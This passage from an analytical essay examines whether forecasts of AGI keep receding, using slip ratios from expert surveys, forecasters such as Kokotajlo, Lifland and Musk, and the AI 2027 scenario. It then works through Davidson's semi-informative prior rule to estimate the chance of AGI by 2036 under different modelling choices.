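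Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer this range. Experts do not always choose it, since two thirds of their predictions fell outside it.

They also tested the *Maes-Garreau law*, the suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) predicted AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law.

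A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting the same wait. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, however long it has already taken, will always put the even-odds date 20 years ahead, so their slip ratio will be exactly 1 until AGI arrives. The cluster also combines forecasts from different people across six decades, so it doesn't show that anyone moved a date.

Armstrong and Sotala also draw a conclusion from 15 predictions that had already failed. The time between making a prediction and the date it gave for AI looked much the same in these as in the others, so they suspected that newer predictions shared the same errors. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 forecast of AI by 2030 could not be among the 15, however bad it was, so the comparison uses cases chosen by their outcome.

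The forecasters may also be less varied than 95 predictions suggest. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one graphed collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Optimists join the field

Even a more varied group of experts would probably give dates that are too early. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on AGI in particular. In MIRI's data, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. This re-analysis contradicts Armstrong and Sotala, who had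 concluded that no category of forecaster stood out.

AI Impacts treats the gaps between the groups' dates as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The true bias may be smaller, because AGI researchers might be basing their earlier dates on something they know. The samples are also small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from others.

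A constant bias toward early dates would make people miss their dates, but it wouldn't make the dates recede. If everyone's forecast is 20 years too early, the forecast dates stay the same until they start to pass. Selection, however, can shift the dates without anyone changing their mind. If more AGI researchers join a panel, for example, its median date moves closer. A fair comparison over time therefore requires asking the same question of the same kind of respondent each time.

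### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with questions that its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes as nearly identical. One question was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports the 2047 date.

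When asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like the same event, the researchers gave much later dates. They answered 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. AI Impacts pointed out that the expected wait fell by one to five decades in fourteen months, depending on the question.

Part of the fall may come from a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts surveyed about 700 researchers from two publication venues in 2022, and 2,778 from six venues in 2023. The dates also depend on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each researcher's answers, which are a few pairs of years and probabilities, and how they combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A change between two surveys is therefore safer to use than either date alone, provided analysts treat both surveys the same way.

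Combining surveys from different sources can make AGI forecasts appear to have slipped when they haven't. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, first published in 2014, in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by about 2040 to 2050. The 2016 survey, which gave 2061, asked different people a different question, so placing the two results in sequence would wrongly suggest that AGI had receded by more than a decade in about two years.

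A newer survey, from December 2024, shows that these researchers could also badly underestimate AI progress. The median estimate among the more than 1,000 who answered was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. (The Millennium problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and the AI proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

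Metaculus forecasts for the weaker of the two AGI questions also seem to have moved earlier. In 2020 one user, Eli Lifland, forecast 2041, and by mid-2026 the median forecast of all users was September 2027. A slip ratio shouldn't be calculated from one person's forecast and a crowd's median, but Lifland has also published a record of his own forecasts for AGI.

### Forecasters who changed direction

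Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo have each given for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

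Kokotajlo's median fell from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. The early figures are rough; the 2070 figure, for example, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040 or earlier. After 2022, he kept to 2027 for two years, moved to 2028 in February 2025 and reached December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to the start of 2035 by January 2026.

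Many other people changed their minds at about the same time. Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts of AGI arriving soon spread rapidly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that opinion shifted back toward later dates in the second half of the year.

The two men's reasons show how selection and the people around a forecaster can affect a date. In 2021 Lifland allowed for the idea that people in AI safety are selected for expecting AGI soon. He thinks he moved to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland was helping to develop, so their two records aren't independent evidence.

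Several newspapers exaggerated the delay in 2025. They compared the single most likely year from *AI 2027* with a median from the new forecasts, which is later because the forecasters also allow for very long delays. Comparing 2027 with December 2030 gives a slip of about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so it had slipped by about two and a half years.

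The dates moved earlier again in 2026. By April both men had brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates moved slightly earlier in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that from then on the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast that ignores possible pauses will tend to be earlier, so anyone extending the series past August has to allow for this change.

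The largest recent change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who then expected it sooner than the rest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AGI, by their definition, before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The midpoint of that range implies a median date at the end of 2027, within about half a year of the date Kokotajlo gave in January 2025.

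The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update was in the right direction but did not go as far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). He adds that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier.

A forecaster whose date always moves the same way ought to notice and correct for it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved closer, then further away, then closer again. This looks more like a strong reaction to each year's news than a habit of predicting dates that are too early.

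Slippage can also be measured by comparing actual progress with the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. The slip ratio is one minus the pace. For example, if a scenario puts an event four years away and progress runs at 75% of its pace, the first year covers nine months of the scenario. If the rest then went to plan, the event would come three months late, a slip ratio of 0.25 for that first year. If the pace stayed at 75%, the event would arrive after five years and four months.

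By this measure, *AI 2027* has a ratio of 0.1 to 0.3, so its events are late but getting closer. That ratio is an average, however, and the August update acknowledges that the speed-up of AI research, on which the scenario's ending depends, was much further behind than the other measures.

### "The end of next year"

Elon Musk is a better example for the sceptic. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (2025). On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of the next year (2027). In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares the two predictions and accuses Musk of quietly pushing back the date. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no reply.

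The date moved two years in about 2.4, a slip ratio of 0.8. The ratio depends on the time of year, so a value below 1 may not mean that AGI is slowly getting closer. "The end of next year" was 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. Someone who predicts "the end of next year" every August has a ratio of exactly 1. Three weeks after the August 2026 statement, according to the headline of *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), Musk gave the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028 for AI that surpasses people in every field. Using 2028 raises the ratio to 1.2.

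In Musk's defence, being superhuman at everything digital sounds harder than being smarter than any one person, so his date for a fixed goal may have slipped less than it appears. But it is hard to hold a forecaster to a target or a date if the target rises whenever the date passes.

Marcus suspects that Musk's dates serve to raise share prices, and says the press is just as easy on other company heads. His example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that the field might now be on a short path to superintelligence, which he had not believed a year earlier. Altman may also be too optimistic, but his timeline had shortened, so he is not an example of a receding date.

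### Too slow or too fast?

People can move a date for AGI without learning anything about AI, so it helps to check their forecasts of things that have since happened. In October 2026 Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

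He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a test score, also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

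In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured figure was then about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reports that a new model had reached roughly 12 hours by early March, although the margin of error ran from about five hours to 66.

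Scoring forecasts early favours Todd's conclusion. Many of them are for the end of December. If AI has already passed a forecast by October, that forecast counts as too slow, but one that AI will fall short of stays open until the year ends. AI may fall short of Todd's own guess of $225 billion in revenue. The result also depends on the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasters who had overshot, though it expresses doubt that forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result.

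Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that influential projections run far ahead of what AI does at work. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds, say, 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), an extrapolation of METR's results gives 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its internal work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

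His explanation is another selection effect. Tests that are marked automatically need tasks with a clear right answer, and real work is messier. This is a persuasive warning about test scores, including most of those Todd uses, but it is less damaging to the November update, which rests mainly on METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published the equivalent figures, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may simply be ahead. Real work can also include tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the measured length.

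Todd and Naam can both be right. Forecasters may have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue while overestimating how well either one predicts the ability to do a whole job. If so, the current dates for AGI will slip again, and the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be among the first to fail.

### For whom does AGI keep slipping?

The table gives approximate slip ratios for each series. Where a forecaster named only a year, the calculation uses the middle of it.

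| Forecaster | Period | Date given | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 to 1970 | 1978, then 1994 | 2 |
| Surveyed AI researchers (every task) | 2016 to 2022 | 2061, then 2060 | −0.2 |
| Surveyed AI researchers (every task) | 2022 to 2023 | 2060, then 2047 | −11 |
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to late 2022 | 2070, then 2027 | −10 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027, then December 2030 | 3.5 |
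| Kokotajlo | January to April 2026 | December 2030, then mid-2029 | −6 |
| Lifland | 2021 to April 2025 | 2060, then 2031 | −8 |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031, then January 2035 | 4.7 |
| Lifland | January to April 2026 | January 2035, then mid-2033 | −6 |
| Musk | April 2024 to August 2026 | End of 2025, then end of 2027 | 0.8 |

Good's predicted dates for AGI kept receding in the 1960s, and Musk's have more or less done the same since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates also receded in 2025, faster than fusion's did between 1976 and 1990. But a rate measured over a few months can be extreme in either direction. From their first recorded forecasts to April 2026, both men's median dates came nearer by five or six years for every year that passed.

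The claim is false of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed between 2016 and 2023. They are the largest group here and the only one recruited by a fixed rule, so their answers deserve more weight than any individual's. Their estimate of 2047 is still two decades away, though, and could start to recede before then. A sceptic can reasonably say that many predicted dates for AGI have passed without it, and that some prominent people keep moving theirs back, but not that the expected date has generally stayed the same distance away.

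## How far do these choices move the probability that AGI keeps slipping?

To estimate the probability that AGI keeps slipping, we need to know how often people meet goals of this kind. The dates people give for AGI only show what they expect. The records described so far do provide rates, but these vary widely depending on how the records are coded. To compare these rates, let "AGI keeps slipping" mean that nobody has built it by the end of 2036, so a 5% chance that AGI arrives in the next ten years is a 95% chance that it keeps slipping.

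### The Japanese results as ten-year chances

The panels that checked Japan's surveys reported what share of topics had come true after roughly 20 years. Converting that share into a chance of arriving within ten years requires assuming a constant hazard, meaning that the same fraction of open goals stays open through each decade. Of the 1992 topics, 90% had not fully come true, so the fraction that stays open through each decade is the square root of 0.90, or about 0.95, and about 5% arrive. In general, if a share *S* has arrived after 20 years, the ten-year chance is 1 − √(1 − *S*).

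| Record | Standard | Arrived after 20 years | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 survey | Fully realised | 28% | 15% |
| 1971 survey | At least partly realised | 64% | 40% |
| 1992 survey | Fully realised | 10% | 5% |
| 1992 survey | At least partly realised | 68% | 43% |
| List of unmet goals | Either | 0% | 0% |

(The verdicts came 17 or 18 years after each survey. Using the exact intervals raises the Japanese figures by one to five percentage points.)

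So the chance that a goal slips for another decade, estimated from the same 1992 topics, is either 57% or 95%, depending on whether partial success counts.

None of these figures is a forecast for AGI. The zero follows from the rule that removes every goal once people meet it. The other figures describe new goals that experts mostly thought were within reach, whereas the goal of AGI is 70 years old and more ambitious than nearly all of them. The figures of 40% and 43% also don't measure the rate a forecaster needs, which is how often partly realised goals become fully realised. That rate matters because language models already do many cognitive tasks as well as people, so a Japanese panel would probably mark AGI "partly realised" today.

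The surveys' own data also contradict the assumption of a constant hazard. If each survey's hazard had stayed constant, a little over 80% of the 4,320 topics would have come at least partly true by 2010, but the panels counted about 70%. Goals that had long been open were less likely to be achieved than new ones, so a forecast for AGI needs a rule in which the chance of success falls as failures accumulate.

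### Davidson's update rule

Davidson, whose list of 11 achievements appeared earlier, built his AGI forecast on such a rule. He started from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace assumed that every daily chance of sunrise, from 0 to 100%, was equally likely before any sunrises were observed, and derived the answer (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is 80% after three sunrises and 99.9% after a thousand.

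Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule counts each year of research without success as a failure. Counting from 1956, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejected this approach because it implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

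His remedy was to replace Laplace's 2 with a number *m*, chosen by looking at comparable projects. After *N* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

1/(*N* + *m*)

In the first year *N* is zero, so the chance is 1/*m*, which he calls the *first-trial probability*. It represents how hard the goal looked before anyone tried. If *m* is 100, the yearly chance starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 170 after 70 years of failure. The chance of success within the first *m* − 1 years, here 99, is 50%.

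After 70 failed years, from 1957 to 2026, the chance of failing again in 2027 is (69 + *m*)/(70 + *m*). If 2027 also fails, the chance for 2028 is (70 + *m*)/(71 + *m*), and so on up to 2036. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036 is the product of these ten fractions. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (69 + *m*)/(79 + *m*). The chance that AGI arrives in those ten years is therefore 10/(79 + *m*).

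| First-trial probability | First ten years, 1957–2036 excluded after 1966 | Davidson's 2021 result, 2021–2036 | Recomputed, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 17% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

(The second column covers the years 1957 to 1966 only.)

Every estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen by exactly three eighths since 2021, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of 16. If *m* is 300, a new 16-year forecast would still give a probability of 4.2%, because six more years without AGI make very little difference to someone who expected to wait centuries.

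If *m* is 300, all 70 years of failure lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Even with Laplace's very optimistic starting value of *m* = 2, the chance after 70 years of failure is 12%. The Jeffreys prior, which reacts more strongly to failure, gives about 6%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% on historical grounds is therefore relying mainly on a prior belief about how hard AGI is, and only slightly on the fact that it is late.

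Davidson's own headline figures from 2021 were higher than most of those in the table because he also allowed for the rapid growth of AI research. He put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. His definition of AGI was slightly stricter than usual because it also required the machine to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

### Which list supports which number?

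Everything now depends on *m*, and this is where the lists come in. Each one suggests a different value.

| List | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 achievements, read optimistically | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Japan's 1971 topics, fully realised | 1/52 | 7.6% |
| Technologies under development in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed society | At most 1/130 | At most 4.8% |
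| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Japan's 1992 topics, fully realised | 1/181 | 3.8% |
| 11 achievements, discounted for selection | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Unmet goals only | None | None |

The Japanese values reproduce each survey's success rate after 20 years. The other values are from Davidson, who preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The lower end reflects his view that we should give a serious scientific field about a 5% chance of reaching a central goal in its first 50 years.

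A list of unmet goals doesn't match any row in the table, because no finite *m* produces a success rate of zero. A sceptic can still believe that *m* is 1,000 or more, but needs a reason other than the list.

The limit of 1/130 comes from the shortest list. Davidson names only the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution as developments that transformed work and society on the scale he expects of AGI. Two in 10,000 years is one in 5,000 per year, which would give AGI a 0.2% chance over the next decade. But technology advances much faster now than it did in the Stone Age, so he made the chance of a transformation proportional to the pace of progress and got between 1/40 and 1/130 for the year 1957. AGI is only one of the transformations that could have happened, so its chance should be no higher.

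This comparison rests on two cases that he chose because they succeeded, and the count depends on what qualifies as a case. Adding electricity and the computer would double both the count and the rate. The choice of what to count as a year of opportunity matters even more, since it changed the rate by a factor of about 40 to 125.

AGI's age also matters a lot when the update rule is applied to the Japanese figures. Under a constant hazard, the 1992 topics gave a ten-year chance of success of 5% if partial success didn't count and 43% if it did. Under the update rule, the same topics imply an *m* of 181 or about 10, which gives a goal that has already failed for 70 years a chance of 3.8% or 11%. Most of the gap disappears because 70 years of failure is more surprising when partial success counts, and so lowers the estimate more.

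### The start date and the unit of effort

AI research got its name in 1956, but other starting dates are defensible. Davidson considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. If *m* is 100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.6% to 7.4%, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 2.1%. If *m* is 1,000, all three dates give between 0.7% and 1%.

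A sceptic could start the count even earlier, in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since then as a failed attempt leaves a chance of 0.1%. But hardly anyone could have built a thinking machine in 3000 BC, so such early years deserve much less weight. Davidson tried weighting them by world population, by economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, a proxy for technological progress. The years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to about 3%.

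Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since 10,000 researchers achieve more in a year than ten do. Davidson took 4% as the typical annual growth rate for a research field and estimated that AI research was growing by 11%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. Counting this way adds past failures as well as future attempts, but on balance it makes AGI more likely. With *m* at 300, the chance of AGI over the next ten years rises from 2.6% to 5.0%.

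He got his highest central estimate, 15% by 2036, by counting growth in the computing power used to train the largest models. His cautious scenario had companies spending $100 million on a single training run by 2036, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster spending does not necessarily raise the forecast, because it also means many of the attempts expected by 2036 have already happened without producing AGI.

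All these versions assume that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. If we allow that it may be impossible, expecting less at the start can leave a person more hopeful later, as Davidson pointed out in a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's optimistic rule. Under that rule, 70 years of failure would be very unlikely, so the failures are strong evidence of impossibility. The belief in impossibility rises to 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.7%. With *m* at 100, the belief rises only to 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.9%. Davidson thinks the initial belief in impossibility should be small anyway, since human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

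### Is being on the list evidence?

A sceptic may feel that AGI's place beside fusion and Mars landings is a further reason to expect delay. Bayes' rule gives a way to check. It says that the odds of AGI slipping, after someone learns that it is on the list, equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio:

(chance of being listed if AGI slips) / (chance of being listed if AGI arrives)

The starting odds already reflect that people set AGI as a goal, missed their dates and are still working on it. Any goal with that record qualifies for the list, whether it will arrive in 2030 or never. The chance of qualifying is therefore 100% in both cases, so the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the odds do not change.

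In the invented example of 1,000 goals, all 84 still open after 70 years belonged on the list, so being listed could not distinguish the 19 that people soon achieved from the other 65.

Membership in a list would be informative if compilers knew something more. Suppose they notice that some overdue goals are getting close, and so list only 60% of those about to arrive but 90% of those that will slip for another decade. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a 5.6% chance of arrival falls to 3.8%. But the evidence in that case is whatever the compilers noticed about the technology, so a forecaster who has already examined the state of AI should not count it again.

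It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. Only the sum of *N* and *m* matters in the update rule, so someone who starts with *m* at 20 and has seen no failures makes the same forecasts as someone who started at 10 and has seen ten. A sceptic who picks a high *m* because AGI is notoriously late, and then enters 70 failed years as *N*, counts the same delay twice. Counting all 70 years twice lowers the chance from 7.8% to 5.0% when *m* is 50, and from 5.6% to 4.0% when it is 100. In the same discussion, Davidson conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his choice of range, in which case, he said, the range was too conservative.

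The entries on a list can also share causes. Fusion and the Mars landing both missed dates partly because Congress would not pay for the plans, so they are not two independent signs that hard technology is slow. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is the correlation between any two. Four cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones.

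A person who regards every success rate as equally likely, and then sees four randomly chosen goals all go unmet for 50 years, should give the next such goal a 17% chance of being met in the same period. If the four goals count as only 1.6 independent cases, the chance is 28%. If someone chose them because they were unmet, they provide no information about the success rate, and the chance stays at the initial 50%. The achievements Davidson cites need a similar correction, since several of them drew on the same twentieth-century growth in science.

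### The choices in order of effect

The table ranks the choices by how much they change the ten-year chance. Unless noted otherwise, the figures are for a goal that has been open for 70 years.

| Choice | Ten-year chance | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping met goals or keeping them (1992 topics) | 0%, or 3.8 to 11% | No limit |
| First-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/50 | 0.9 to 7.8% | 8.4 |
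| Start date, from 1650 to 2000 (*m* = 100) | 2.1 to 7.4% | 3.6 |
| Full or partial realisation (1992 topics) | 3.8 to 11% | 2.9 |
| Counting years or researchers (*m* = 300) | 2.6 to 5.0% | 1.9 |
| Coding of abandoned goals (invented ten goals, open for 20 years) | 7 to 13% | 1.8 |
| A 20% initial belief that AGI is impossible, or none (*m* = 100) | 3.9 to 5.6% | 1.4 |
| Counting AGI's delay twice or once (*m* = 100) | 4.0 to 5.6% | 1.4 |
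| Being on the list | No change | 1 |

The order of these choices depends partly on the ranges used. Moving the start date back to 5000 BC without any weighting would put it in second place. For new goals, the choice between full and partial realisation would tie with the first-trial probability, at a ratio of more than eight.

The coding of promised dates does not appear because it does not affect whether a goal arrives by 2036. It affects the separate claim that AGI will miss the next date someone gives for it.

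### Objections to the rule

The rule treats research as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. But real research builds on earlier work, so AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson discussed this objection in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his work.

His models in which AGI requires several parts gave similar answers only because they leave open how many parts remained in 2020, which could have been just one. If we know that several unrelated parts are missing, the probability of AGI by 2036 is much lower. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of completing all the remaining parts by then is 12% for one part, 1.5% for two and 0.2% for three. This calculation probably exaggerates the difficulty, because it ignores how quickly researchers solved the other parts, and because one improvement in language models can advance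 translation, programming and mathematics together.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the model, called the model useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The objection is right about the single year 1957, but the forecasts don't depend on the length of a trial. Someone who expects an even chance of success within 99 years can use 1,188 monthly trials instead of 99 yearly ones and choose the monthly probability to match. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.6% either way. The forecaster has to judge the 99-year figure, which is difficult but not meaningless.

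Economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Readers of any forecast made with this rule should look for *m* first.

Another reviewer complained that a single probability doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, and that no list of factors would be complete. A hostile government might ban AI research, for example, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Davidson agreed that his results omitted such unknowns. He answered the point about uncertainty with an example in which a low probability of AGI does not settle what to do about it. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Only one of five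 equally credible views is that AGI is near. Investing is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so a person who maximises the average would not invest. But not investing could turn out 2 points worse than investing, while investing could turn out only 1 point worse than not investing, so a person who wants to minimise the greatest possible regret would invest.

### The present state of AI

The largest omission is progress in AI so far, which Davidson leaves out deliberately. He asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, reporting how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. That person has never heard of chess computers or language models. The rule would therefore give fusion power much the same chance as AGI if both had the same *m* and the same start date, however different their recent progress.

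In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was plainly not about to run a company or do scientific research. He calculated that anyone who could rule out AGI until the end of 2025 should cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. That correction was reasonable, and AGI by his definition did not arrive before 2026. But AI now proves famous conjectures and writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so the omitted evidence no longer clearly supports a lower figure.

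By Bayes' rule, to raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.6% to 50%, AI's recent progress must be 17 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. Someone who starts from 7.8% needs a ratio of 12, and someone who starts from 0.9% needs 107. Optimists have to avoid double counting too. Mathematical proofs, programming skill and rising revenue all come from the same improvements in the same models, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would overstate the evidence.

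Davidson says such a rule is of little use when better evidence is available. Nobody would use past intervals to estimate the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it. No one has comparable information about AGI, but there is far more direct evidence than there was in 2021. How far it should move the forecast depends mainly on what current models still lack. If the poor judgement METR found in them is the last major gap, and that gap is closing, a ratio of 17 is easy to defend. If it is one of several unrelated gaps, the proofs and the code may be of little help in predicting when researchers will close the others.
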